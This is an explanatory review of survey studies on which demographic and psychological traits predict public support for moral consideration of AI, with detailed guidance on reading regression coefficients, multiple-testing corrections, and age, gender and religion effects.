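# Who supports moral consideration for AI: individual predictors and how well they replicate

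## What the surveys measure and how to read an effect size

Moral consideration of AI means treating an AI system's interests as mattering for the system's own sake, not merely because harming it would upset its owner or users. Scholars have debated for decades whether a machine could merit it. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) gathered 294 academic works on the question, the oldest from 1988, and found little data on what the general public thinks.

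Researchers survey people about whether AIs deserve respect, legal protection or rights, and record traits such as age, gender, religion, politics, diet, taste in fiction and experience with AI. A trait is a predictor of an attitude if the two are statistically associated, whether or not the trait causes the attitude. If science fiction fans show more concern for AIs, the fiction may have made them more concerned, or people already inclined to such concern may have sought out the fiction.

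A predictor found in only one sample may be a chance result. It becomes credible when a different group of people, answering comparable questions, shows the same pattern. This is hard to check because studies define "support" differently and report results in different units.

### Moral patients and sentience

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong. Most adults are both, while a newborn is only a patient. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) point out in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* that debates about robot rights are mostly about whether robots are moral patients, because the rights would exist to stop people from wronging robots.

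Scholars disagree about what makes something a moral patient. Harris and Anthis found that they invoke sentience or consciousness most often, though some prefer autonomy, rationality or the social relations between people and machines. Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

Surveys treat sentience in three ways. Some ask respondents to assume that AI is sentient and then ask what would follow. For example, Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, told respondents to think of AI "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used the broader concept of subjective experience, which includes seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. Other studies ask about robots and AIs in general and leave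 respondents to decide whether they feel anything.

Describing an AI as sentient can affect survey answers. Martínez and Winter cite earlier studies in which people showed more moral consideration for an AI described as able to feel, but add that it is unclear how far this finding applies to support for legal protection. Someone can agree that an AI should have rights if it is sentient and still believe that no such AI will ever exist.

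### The main studies and their samples

Pauketat and Anthis (2022) tested the widest range of psychological predictors in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*. They recruited 300 US residents through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the 283 who passed an attention check. The sample was young (34 on average), 60% female and left-leaning, with a mean of 2.96 on a political scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and measured 16 psychological traits, beliefs and feelings alongside the usual demographic questions. A sample like this is useful for finding candidate predictors, but it is poor for estimating how common an attitude is.

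The same two researchers work at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York that also runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, from 2021. The polling company Ipsos filled quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US census. Weighting reduces precision, so the 1,232 respondents gave estimates about as precise as 942 unweighted respondents would have. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in a second *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* report, repeated the questionnaire after the release of ChatGPT, with one minor change of wording. For the 2024 wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate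 Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*, surveyed both Ipsos and Prolific respondents and found that the two groups' attitudes differed.

Dreksler and colleagues asked the same questions of the US public and of AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. They recruited the public on Prolific to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Of the 9,407 researchers who received an invitation, 6.2% took part. The invitation mentioned only that the survey was about AI, so a special interest in machine consciousness should not have influenced who took part. But with such a low response rate, respondents may have self-selected in other ways.

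De Graaf and colleagues surveyed Americans in April 2020 and Europeans and Asians in May 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. The Europeans and Asians had to pass an English test, so those samples represent English speakers at best. Martínez and Winter used Prolific's "representative sample" option and had each respondent rate sentient AI alongside eight other groups, including corporations, animals and people not yet born.

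| Study | Fieldwork | People analysed | What they judged | Level of support, for scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and Anthis | 2021 | 283 US residents | Robots and AIs, present and future | Pro-rights policies: 2.50 on a 1–5 scale |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 US adults | Mostly sentient AIs | 48% would include them in the moral circle |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2023 | Apr–May 2023 | 1,169 US adults | Same | Largely as in 2021 |
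| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2024 | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,099 (Ipsos) and 1,510 (Prolific) US adults | Same | Concern for treatment: 3.98 on a 1–7 scale (Ipsos) |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 825 US adults, 582 AI researchers | AI with subjective experience | Rights to energy, updates and the like: 49% of the public, 35% of researchers |
| De Graaf and colleagues | Apr 2020, May 2021 | 200 in the US, 97 in the EU, 142 from Asia | Robots | Functional rights 5.02, sociopolitical rights 3.47, on 1–7 scales |
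| Martínez and Winter | Published 2021 | 1,061 US adults | Sentient AI | Legal protection 50 out of 100; personhood 33% |

Measured public support depends on the question. In the first AIMS wave, 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but about a quarter agreed that the welfare of AIs is among the most important social issues. These percentages exclude respondents who chose "No opinion", who averaged 17% on questions about how to treat sentient AIs. If that average held for the respect question, the 75% would be about 62% of the whole sample.

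When Pauketat and colleagues averaged several items into an index, they scored "No opinion" as the midpoint of the scale. This was a reasonable way to avoid losing respondents, but it pulls the average of a group with more undecided people towards the middle. A predictor's association with the index can therefore reflect indecision rather than moderate opinion.

### What counts as support

Mind perception is the extent to which a person attributes thoughts or feelings to an entity, which is distinct from supporting protections for it. Pauketat and Anthis had people rate AIs from 0 to 100 on three cognitive capacities, such as thinking analytically, and three emotional ones, such as having feelings, and averaged all six. Someone who rated AIs 100 on every cognitive capacity and 0 on every emotional one would score 50. The AIMS index also averages two cognitive and two emotional items, so its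 2024 Ipsos mean of 45.6 could come from a public that rates AIs high on thinking and very low on feeling. Pauketat and Anthis also asked separately about AIs that existed in 2021, which averaged 36, and future AIs, which averaged 55.

Questions about moral concern measure the attitude more directly. AIMS respondents state how much concern they think they should show for eleven kinds of AI, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains. In a related measure, moral expansiveness, people place entities in an inner circle, an outer circle, the fringes or outside the boundary of concern. In the version that Pauketat and Anthis used, only two of the twelve entities were robots or AIs. The others included a family member, a refugee, a chicken and an apple tree, so the total score mostly reflects how widely a person extends concern in general.

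Moral exclusion, which the researchers also call scope of justice, is the denial that standards of fairness apply to an entity. Respondents rated statements such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too", and the researchers reversed the scores, so high scores mean less moral consideration. A trait that goes with more consideration therefore has a negative coefficient, which is easy to misread in a results table.

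Support for rights or policy can mean support for many different things. In the study by De Graaf and colleagues, answers about 20 possible rights fell into two clusters. One contained sociopolitical rights, such as voting and owning property, and the other contained mostly what a robot needs to function, such as energy and updates. The second cluster also included the right not to be abused. The researchers suggest that people may have understood abuse of a robot as damage to somebody's property, which would make the answer a judgement about owners.

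Legal status is also a poor stand-in for moral concern. In Martínez and Winter's survey, respondents wanted slightly less legal protection for corporations (48 out of 100) than for sentient AI (50). Yet 54% accepted that at least some corporations are "persons" and 67% would let corporations bring lawsuits, compared with 33% and 35% for sentient AI. People evidently use these legal categories for purposes other than ranking whose welfare counts.

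Willingness to protest is a stated intention to act, for instance to join an online campaign against discrimination towards AIs. The AIMS reports include an index called "Pro-AS Activism" (AS stands for artificial sentience), but only one of its nine items concerns joining a demonstration. The other eight cover bans, safeguards, welfare standards, legal rights, campaigns and research funding, so a predictor of "activism" in AIMS mainly predicts policy views.

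Donations are the only outcome that cost respondents money. Pauketat and Anthis gave each participant a two-dollar bonus and let them donate any part of it to one of five organisations, and participants gave 29 cents on average.

How far these measures overlap can be read from their correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 1 two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, at −1 one falls steadily as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship. These are the correlations among six of the nine outcomes in that study:

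| | Future mind perception | Moral expansiveness | Moral exclusion | Willingness to protest | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral expansiveness | .16 | | | | |
| Moral exclusion | −.58 | −.26 | | | |
| Willingness to protest | .53 | .24 | −.80 | | |
| Policy support | .60 | .30 | −.81 | .77 | |
| Donation | .09 | .17 | −.15 | .10 | .13 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Policy support correlates at −.81 with moral exclusion, so the two share about two thirds of their variation. Its correlation with donations is .13, a shared variation of less than 2%, so using policy support to guess who would donate would be barely better than chance.

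The link may be weak because donating costs money, while agreeing with a statement doesn't. Or the donations may be a poor measure of concern for AIs, since the two most popular choices were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but the choice of charities is reason enough not to treat the donation as a costly test of concern for AIs. The strong correlations should also be discounted somewhat, because the measures of exclusion, protest and policy support all used similarly worded agreement sliders in the same sitting, which by itself tends to make answers correlate.

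Pauketat and Anthis also ran a factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike. They summarised the results as three broad dimensions: mind perception, the general widening of the moral circle, and a practical dimension that includes moral exclusion, protest and policy support. So if one study links a trait to moral exclusion and another links it to policy support, the results corroborate each other fairly well. If a trait predicts mind perception in one study but not donations in another, that is not a failed replication, because the studies measured different things.

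Support for banning sentient AI falls outside these groups, because people can want a ban either to protect AIs from suffering or to protect humans from AIs. Pauketat and colleagues found that caution about developing artificial sentience was uncorrelated with moral consideration of sentient AIs.

### Reading a coefficient

A correlation takes two variables at a time. Older people may also be more conservative and use less technology, so a correlation between age and some attitude could come from any of the three. Multiple regression estimates them together, by finding the equation that best predicts the outcome:

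predicted score = *a* + *b*₁ × age + *b*₂ × political orientation + …

Each *b* is an unstandardized coefficient. It is the difference in the outcome, in the outcome's own units, associated with a one-unit increase in the predictor when the other predictors in the equation stay fixed.

Pauketat and Anthis report *b* = −0.27 for age as a predictor of how much mind people attribute to future AIs. Each additional year of age goes with a rating 0.27 points lower on the 0–100 scale. The coefficient looks negligible because a year is a small unit. The expected difference between two people forty years apart in age is 40 × 0.27, or about 11 points.

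Whether 11 points is a lot depends on how much people's scores vary. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 22.68 for this outcome, so 11 points is about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the two age groups overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen younger person would attribute more mind to future AIs than a randomly chosen person forty years older about 63 times in 100.

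The standardized coefficient, β, expresses the same result with both variables measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation of age in the sample was 13.00 years, so

β = *b* × (SD of age ÷ SD of outcome) = −0.27 × (13.00 ÷ 22.68) ≈ −.15

A β of −.15 and a gap of half a standard deviation describe the same slope. The β is for an age difference of 13 years, and the gap is for a difference of 40 years, about three times as large.

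The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.48 to −0.05, or a difference of 2 to 19 points between people forty years apart in age. The calculation assumes the slope is the same at all ages, although only 22 of the 283 participants were 58 or older.

Standardizing helps when comparing associations because raw coefficients depend on the scale. For age and moral exclusion, which is measured on a seven-point scale, the same study gives *b* = 0.01 and β = .12. The *b* for age and mind perception is 27 times as large, but the two associations are similar in strength when measured by β.

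β has a weakness of its own when the predictor is a yes-or-no trait. There *b* is easy to read, since it is the difference between the two groups. β depends on how common the trait is. In the 2024 Ipsos sample of Pauketat and colleagues 0.5% were vegan. Even if vegans scored a full standard deviation above everyone else, β would be only about .07. It would correctly indicate that veganism explains little of the variation in the population, and it would hide a large difference between vegans and others.

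Papers also use "beta" for different quantities. The "unstandardized betas" in the AIMS reports are *b* values. Martínez and Winter use "Beta" for coefficients on two different scales. Their results for personhood and standing come from logistic regression, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes and gives coefficients as changes in the logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.1. None of these figures can be ranked against a β without conversion.

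### Explained variance and regression in steps

Explained variance, *R*², is the share of the variation in people's answers that all the predictors in a regression together account for. It runs from 0 to 1. The full set of predictors in Pauketat and Anthis accounted for 70% of the variance in moral exclusion, 63% in policy support, 44% in future mind perception, 19% in donations and 17% in moral expansiveness.

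The larger effect sizes are partly due to similarity between predictor and outcome. One of the predictors was agreement with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Unsurprisingly, people who agree with this also deny that fairness applies to artificial beings. A demographic trait with a much smaller coefficient can be more informative, because it shares no wording with the attitude measure.

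Adding any predictor to the equation, even a useless one, also raises *R*². Adjusted *R*² corrects for this. With 30 predictor terms and 283 people, the correction is large, lowering the figure for moral expansiveness from 17% to 7%.

The researchers entered their predictors in six steps: demographics, outlook on the future, social attitudes, wider beliefs and norms, attitudes to technology, and emotions towards AIs. They recorded the rise in *R*² at each step, which shows what each group of predictors contributes beyond those before it. For future mind perception, demographics explained 10% of the variance, and the later steps added 0, 8, 12, 12 and 2 percentage points (the published figures are rounded).

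The order affects every coefficient as well. The study reports each one from the step at which that predictor first entered. The coefficient for age is therefore adjusted for gender, income, education, religion, politics and the other demographics, but not for any belief about machines. The coefficients for attitudes to technology are adjusted for everything in the four earlier steps. Predictors that overlap with later ones look stronger if they are entered first, so small differences in β between steps do not establish which predictor matters more. The researchers chose the order on theoretical grounds, with general traits ahead of specific attitudes.

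De Graaf and colleagues used a procedure with a confusingly similar name, "step-wise" regression, which selects predictors based on the data to find the fewest that explain the most. They ran it separately within three groups of respondents, formed partly from the respondents' views on rights. The resulting coefficients are not comparable with those from a whole sample, because selecting predictors this way tends to make their coefficients too large, and because the coefficients describe differences among like-minded people.

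### Many tests at once

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no association in the population. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below .05. If there is no association, a single test will still give a significant result about one time in twenty. Testing 30 predictor terms against nine outcomes produces 270 coefficients, so even if none of the associations were real, we would expect 13 or 14 to be significant by chance.

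The false discovery rate correction (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) limits the expected share of false positives among a study's significant results. Roughly, the analyst ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. A result counts as significant if its corrected value is below the threshold.

The correction raised the *p*-value for the age coefficient from about .017 to .085, above the .05 threshold for significance. The first step of that regression had 15 coefficients (14 for demographics, plus the constant *a*), and age had the third-smallest *p*-value among them. Multiplying .017 by 15 and dividing by 3 gives .085, the corrected figure that Pauketat and Anthis report. This match indicates that they corrected within each regression and not across all nine outcomes, which would have been stricter.

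A corrected *p* of .085 means that, after accounting for the number of tests, we can't distinguish the association with age from chance using this sample alone. That doesn't show that age is irrelevant, and the best estimate is still a difference of 11 points over forty years.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change a survey's overall findings. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices between 2021 and 2023, a period in which ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, and nine differences remained statistically significant after correction. The significant increases included perceived threat from AI and mind perception. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell in the raw figures, but that decline was not significant after correction.

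## Age and gender

Nearly every survey of attitudes to AI records age and gender, so these are the easiest traits to compare across samples. But most research on them concerns AI as a technology rather than moral consideration for it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) review this research in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, and the pattern is fairly regular. Older Americans trust AI less than younger ones and support its development less. Women worry more than men about robot nurses, about what AI will do to their children and about their own security. Palm and colleagues add that such findings are sometimes inconsistent and may reflect how familiar people are with AI.

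These results don't establish that people support moral consideration for AI, because someone can be delighted with a chatbot and still regard it as a tool.

### Growing older, generation and period

If people in their sixties show less concern for AIs than people in their twenties, the difference could reflect age or generation. Growing older may make people less willing to extend concern to machines. Or people born around 1960 may never have been very willing, because they grew up when computers filled whole rooms and could not talk (a generation, or cohort, effect). The date of the survey also matters, because events such as the release of ChatGPT can shift everyone's answers at once (a period effect).

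A little algebra shows why one survey cannot separate these. Let α be the change in a person's score for each year of ageing, γ the difference for each later year of birth, and π the change in everyone's score with each calendar year:

score = constant + α × age + γ × birth year + π × survey year

Within a single survey, someone a year older was also born a year earlier, so the slope that researchers measure is α − γ, where α is the effect of ageing one year and γ is the effect of being born one year later. Pauketat and Anthis measured a slope of −0.27 points per year for the mind people attribute to future AIs. Ageing alone could produce that slope (α = −0.27, γ = 0), and so could generation alone (α = 0, γ = 0.27). The slope is also compatible with α = 0.10 and γ = 0.37, in which case people attribute more mind to future AIs as they age, but the old still score below the young because they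 were born earlier.

The difference affects forecasts of opinion. If the slope comes entirely from ageing, the average stays the same, because young people replace those who have grown old. If it comes entirely from differences between generations, replacing today's adults with people born twenty years later would raise the average by 20 × 0.27, or 5.4 points.

Repeating the survey does not by itself separate the effects of age, cohort and period. Following people of one birth year from wave to wave gives α + π, and comparing people of the same age in successive waves gives γ + π. But subtracting α − γ from α + π also gives γ + π, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. Interviewing the same people each time does not solve this, because they age as the calendar advances. Researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data, for instance that three years of ageing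 change nobody's view of robots. Sudden breaks are easier to interpret than steady trends. If concern jumped between people born in 1980 and 1981, and the jump stayed at those birth years in every later wave, ageing could not explain it.

The AIMS survey repeats its questions, but over too short a span to detect a slow generational change. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues' averages for the four mind-perception items come to 45.5 overall. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 45.6 for the Ipsos respondents of late 2024. Even if the age slope were entirely generational, three years of population turnover would move the average by only about 0.8 of a point, while the sampling error in comparing two waves of this size is around two points either way. Mind perception also rose between the 2021 and 2023 waves, too fast for ageing or turnover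 to explain, and short-term movements like that easily hide a generational change.

### Age and generation in the 2021 Prolific sample

In Pauketat and Anthis's sample, older participants attributed less mind to future AIs (β = −.15), had slightly narrower moral circles (β = −.07) and scored higher on moral exclusion (β = .12), where a higher score means less consideration. Pauketat and Anthis chose these three outcomes to represent the rest, and none of the three associations with age was significant after correction.

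The near-zero result for moral expansiveness is unsurprising because most of that scale is not about AIs. All 14 demographic terms together accounted for 3% of the variance in it, less than the roughly 5% expected from 14 random variables.

These coefficients may understate the difference between young and old people, because the same regression step controls for how often people interact with AIs or follow media about them. If younger people give AIs more moral consideration partly because they have more contact with them, the coefficient for contact captures that part of the difference.

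The researchers also compared four generations, without preregistering the comparison or controlling for other variables. The table gives each group's mean. "Value of feelings" refers to the question of whether an AI's feelings are worth the same as a human's.

| Outcome | Generation Z, 18–25 (81 people) | Millennials, 26–41 (131) | Generation X, 42–57 (49) | Boomers, 58–76 (22) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
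| Mind, current AIs (0–100) | 37.26 | 38.73 | 30.83 | 31.45 | .073 |
| Mind, future AIs (0–100) | 59.63 | 55.17 | 49.53 | 46.00 | .021 |
| Value of feelings, current AIs (1–7) | 1.87 | 2.17 | 1.64 | 1.25 | .006 |
| Value of feelings, future AIs (1–7) | 3.61 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 1.84 | < .001 |
| Moral exclusion (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.78 | 5.52 | 5.68 | .008 |
| Willingness to protest (1–7) | 2.96 | 2.83 | 2.21 | 1.67 | .001 |
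| Policy support (1–5) | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.20 | 1.81 | < .001 |
| Moral expansiveness (0–36) | 17.65 | 17.08 | 17.90 | 15.86 | .324 |
| Donation ($0–2) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 | .931 |

Mean policy support falls from 2.68 in Generation Z to 1.81 among Boomers, a gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample included only 22 Boomers, but the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published means and standard deviations is roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points, well above zero. A more serious concern is that these 22 people may not represent their age group. People over 57 who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, and this sample can't show how those others would have answered.

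For policy support, willingness to protest and the value of future AIs' feelings, the decline occurs mainly between Millennials and Generation X, at about age 42. Both younger groups differed significantly from both older groups, but Generation Z did not differ from Millennials, nor Generation X from Boomers. Even Generation Z averaged below 3, the midpoint of the policy scale, so the youngest participants also leaned against these policies, but less strongly.

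Older participants gave away as much of their bonus as younger ones did, and their moral circles were not reliably narrower (last two rows of the table). The age gap in this sample appears on questions about AIs in particular, which counts against the idea that older people are just less concerned about others in general.

Everyone took the survey in the same year, so "Millennial" just means people aged 26 to 41, and this analysis cannot separate an effect of generation from an effect of age.

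### Age in the larger surveys

Pauketat and colleagues report that age consistently predicted moral consideration in the 2021 AIMS wave, but their summary does not give the direction. They used weighted regressions, with demographic traits in the first step and psychological tendencies in the second.

For 2024 the direction follows from a different analysis. Pauketat and colleagues wanted to know why their Ipsos respondents scored higher than their Prolific respondents on six indices. They used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method that splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part due to the make-up of the groups and a remainder. The part due to age is

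contribution of age = (mean age in Ipsos − mean age in Prolific) × coefficient for age

The Ipsos respondents were slightly older than the Prolific respondents. About 39% of the Ipsos respondents were 55 or over, compared with 36.5% of the Prolific respondents, and 28% were under 35, compared with 32%. The Ipsos mean age minus the Prolific mean age is therefore almost certainly positive, so age's contribution has the same sign as its coefficient. Pauketat and colleagues use the same reasoning to interpret their figures for exposure to AI.

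| Index, AIMS 2024 | Ipsos mean minus Prolific mean | Share of gap due to age | Share of gap due to sex | Older people score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, current AIs (0–100) | 4.99 | −5.3% | 0.1% | Lower |
| Moral concern for eleven kinds of AI | 0.43 | −3% | 0.2% | Lower |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AIs (1–7) | 0.19 | −8.7% | −0.2% | Lower |
| Support for protecting sentient AIs, the "activism" index (1–7) | 0.23 | −8.2% | 0.0% | Lower |
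| Caution about developing sentient AI (1–7) | 0.31 | 1.3% | 1.3% | Higher |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | 0.25 | −4.8% | 0.4% | Lower |

In 2024, older respondents attributed less mind to AIs, showed less concern for them and gave less support to protecting them. They were also slightly more cautious about building sentient AI, even though they felt less threatened by AI. The published shares have no margins of error, so they show the direction of each association in these data but not whether each one differs from zero.

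The percentages are small because the two samples were so close in age. By a rough calculation from the midpoints of the age bands, the Ipsos respondents were about 1.3 years older on average. Age contributed −5.3% of a 4.99-point gap in mind perception, or −0.26 points, which makes the slope about −0.2 points per year, or 8 points over forty years. Pauketat and Anthis found 11 points over the same span for future AIs. For concern about the treatment of sentient AIs, the same calculation gives about half a point over forty years on a seven-point scale. The comparable figure for moral exclusion in the study by Pauketat and Anthis is about 0.6 of a point towards less consideration. The agreement is encouraging, but the 2024 figures could easily be off by half, because three broad age bands give a poor estimate of a small difference in age.

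A third sample comes from Dreksler and colleagues, who ran exploratory regressions of answers to their main questions on age, gender, religiosity, politics and use of generative AI, without correcting for the number of tests. Among the US public, older respondents were less likely to think that an AI with subjective experience should have computing rights, such as access to energy and updates, or the autonomy to act freely.

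Older respondents were also less likely to think that such an AI should be held accountable for its actions. Older people may be less inclined to see an AI as either a moral patient or a moral agent. A reluctance to grant AIs rights would not explain this result, because accountability is a burden. The broader explanation would also fit older people's lower mind perception scores in the other two samples, but nobody has tested it directly.

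In the same survey, neither age nor gender significantly predicted when the public or AI researchers expected an AI with subjective experience to exist. This seems to conflict with the idea that older people see less potential for minds in machines, since they should then give later dates. But the dates varied widely. Members of the public who named the year by which such an AI would be 50% likely gave a median of 2050, a mean of 2179 and a standard deviation of 463 years. In a regression, a few very distant dates can hide a modest difference between young and old.

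Together, the surveys provide decent evidence that older Americans show somewhat less moral consideration for AIs. The difference is in the same direction in three separate data collections and on several kinds of question. Where its size can be estimated, it is modest, perhaps a third of a standard deviation between people forty years apart in age, holding politics and experience with AI constant. It is unclear whether today's young adults will keep their views as they age. All of the responses also date from 2024 or earlier, and changes in the technology could alter the age difference, for example if one age group takes to new systems faster than another.

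### Two opposed expectations about women

There are reasonable grounds for expecting women to show more moral consideration for AIs than men, and reasonable grounds for expecting less.

If concern for one kind of nonhuman extends to others, women should show more concern for AIs than men do. Dreksler and colleagues found that, among the public, women were more in favour than men of society protecting the welfare of animals and the environment for their own sake. In the 2021 AIMS data, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who gave more consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to sentient AIs.

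If people's moral views of AIs follow their feelings about the technology, women should give AIs less moral consideration than men. In the studies that Palm and colleagues review, women are slower to adopt AI, less optimistic about it at work and more worried about the harm it could do. They also list gender among the main correlates of concern about AI in their own survey of 1,330 US adults.

That last step is uncertain, because a person can like a technology without thinking that it has interests. Pauketat and Anthis declined to predict how affinity for technology would relate to moral consideration because this affinity may not matter if people think of AI mainly as a tool.

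Both expectations could also be right and cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than men on concern for animals and 0.3 lower on enthusiasm for AI, and that each standard deviation of either trait goes with 0.3 standard deviations more moral consideration of AIs. Concern for animals then contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09 to the gender difference and enthusiasm for AI contributes −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09, so the total difference is zero. A researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that gender is unrelated to moral consideration of AIs through either trait.

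### The gender coefficients

Pauketat and Anthis compared men with a combined group of women and non-binary participants. The combined group attributed 3.9 points less mind to future AIs than men did (β = −.08). It also scored 0.41 points higher on the 36-point measure of moral expansiveness (β = .04) and 0.08 points higher on moral exclusion (β = .02), where a higher score means less consideration. None of the three differences was close to significant.

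All three coefficients could easily be due to chance, so no conclusion should be drawn from their signs, which fit a mixture of the two expectations (less mind attributed to machines and a slightly wider moral circle in general). The confidence intervals do put a rough limit on the size of any difference. The interval for moral exclusion runs from 0.34 points lower to 0.50 points higher, so a gap of more than about a third of a standard deviation in either direction is unlikely. For future mind, the interval includes a deficit of up to 0.43 standard deviations.

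Another problem with using these coefficients to decide between the two expectations is that Pauketat and Anthis entered gender in the same step as diet and frequency of contact with AI. People who avoid meat often care most about animals, and contact with AI is closely tied to comfort with it. The regression therefore compares men and women with similar diets and similar contact with AI, which removes part of each effect that gender was expected to have. It cannot show whether women and men differ overall.

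In contrast to these null results, Pauketat and colleagues call gender, like age, a consistent predictor in the 2021 AIMS survey. Sample size could explain part of the discrepancy. AIMS had the equivalent of 942 respondents, enough for a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between men and women to reach significance. In Pauketat and Anthis's smaller study, the difference would have had to be about 0.26, so a small real difference could be significant in AIMS but not in their study.

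The other reason is that AIMS counts caution about developing artificial sentience as moral consideration, although this caution does not track concern for sentient AIs. It is one of the six indices on which Pauketat and colleagues ran their regressions, so a trait could be considered a predictor of moral consideration partly because it predicts support for bans. Calling gender a "consistent" predictor implies that it predicted more than one index, but readers cannot assume that all the associations run in the direction of more concern.

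### Concern for AIs, or caution about building them?

In the 2024 decomposition, sex accounted for 1.3% of the 0.31-point gap in caution between the Ipsos and Prolific samples, or 0.004 points. Women made up 51% of the Ipsos respondents and 50% of the Prolific respondents, so a positive contribution from sex means that women scored higher. The contribution is small because the share of women differed by only about one percentage point. Dividing the contribution by that difference gives a coefficient of 0.4 points on the seven-point scale (0.004 ÷ 0.01).

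The same division for the other indices in Pauketat and colleagues' data shows that women score about 0.1 points higher than men on perceived threat and on moral concern for the eleven kinds of AI, and half a point higher on the 100-point scale of mind perception. Women score about 0.04 points lower on concern for the treatment of sentient AIs, and women and men barely differ in their support for protecting sentient AIs.

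These coefficients are approximate because the published percentages of women are rounded. The true difference in those percentages could be as large as two points, which would cut the coefficient for caution to 0.2. But the difference is the same for every index, so rounding changes all the coefficients by the same proportion. Caution is still about ten times as strongly related to gender as concern for treatment is, and in the opposite direction.

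Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern using different questions. Among the public, women were generally more opposed than men to developing AI systems with subjective experience. They were also more opposed to governments waiting to regulate such systems until they exist or are about to exist. Each respondent saw a random seven of the fourteen statements on governance and risk, so only about half the sample answered any one of them, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. The agreement with AIMS makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for either survey alone.

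That survey provides less evidence about views on whether society should protect the welfare of AIs. The gender differences that Dreksler and colleagues highlight among the public are about animals and the environment. But they describe only some of their significant results, so men and women may still have differed about AIs.

Among the AI researchers, women were more likely than men to support regulation now and also more likely to support no regulation at all, although the two positions contradict each other. The sample included few women, and each respondent saw only some of the statements, so these results are weak evidence about gender differences.

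Gender therefore seems to predict caution rather than concern. It is harder to establish why women are more cautious. People can want a ban for the AIs' sake or for humans', and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which motive drives support for regulation. The AIMS index is also hard to interpret because only one of its three items concerns sentient AI. The other two propose bans on AI-enhanced humans and on robot–human hybrids, which a person could support without having any view on the welfare of machines.

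A general wariness about the technology, of the kind Palm and colleagues describe, explains women's caution better than pity for AIs does. If pity were the main cause, women should also show more concern than men about how people treat sentient AIs and more support for protecting them, but in the 2024 data they do not. Compassion may also play some part, since women score slightly higher on moral concern for particular kinds of AI.

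## Religiosity

Religion could affect views of AI more directly than age or gender, because some doctrines are about which beings matter and why. But surveys usually measure only whether people have a religion or how religious they are, and two people who give the same answer may disagree about souls, animals and machines.

Affiliation means identifying with a religion, whether or not a person practices it. Strength is how much religion matters to a person, or how often they pray or attend services. Doctrine is what they believe, for example that humans have an immaterial soul or that God set humans apart from the rest of creation.

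Pauketat and Anthis divided participants into religious and not religious. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to rate themselves from 1 ("not at all religious") to 7 ("very religious"), which measures how religious people consider themselves but not what they believe. The AI researchers they surveyed included people in China and Israel as well as the West, so followers of very different faiths could give the same rating.

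### The argument from the soul

The usual reason for expecting religious people to show AIs less moral consideration is an argument with two premises:

1. A being has moral standing only if it has a soul.
2. A machine cannot have a soul.
3. Therefore a machine cannot have moral standing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who accepts both is committed to it. But many religious people may not accept both.

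Believers can reject the first premise because they think God asks people to care for the natural world, whether or not rivers and forests have souls. This kind of duty could extend to machines. It would not always be moral consideration in the strict sense, since a person might owe the care to God rather than to the machine, but someone who accepted the duty could still answer "yes" to a survey question about protecting AI.

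The general public does not seem to require a soul for moral consideration either. On a scale from −2 to 2, Dreksler and colleagues' US respondents averaged 1.59 in support of protecting the environment's welfare for its own sake, compared with 1.61 for animals, 1.84 for humans and 0.10 for AI with subjective experience. Unless most respondents believe that the environment has a soul, lacking one can't be the whole reason for AI's low score.

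The second premise is also open to the religious objection that an all-powerful God could give a soul to a machine. Alan Turing made this argument in 1950 in reply to the claim that only beings with souls can think. Some traditions also hold that objects have spirits. Pauketat and Anthis cite scholars who trace techno-animism, the belief that technological objects can have a spirit or life force, partly to Shinto beliefs in Japan.

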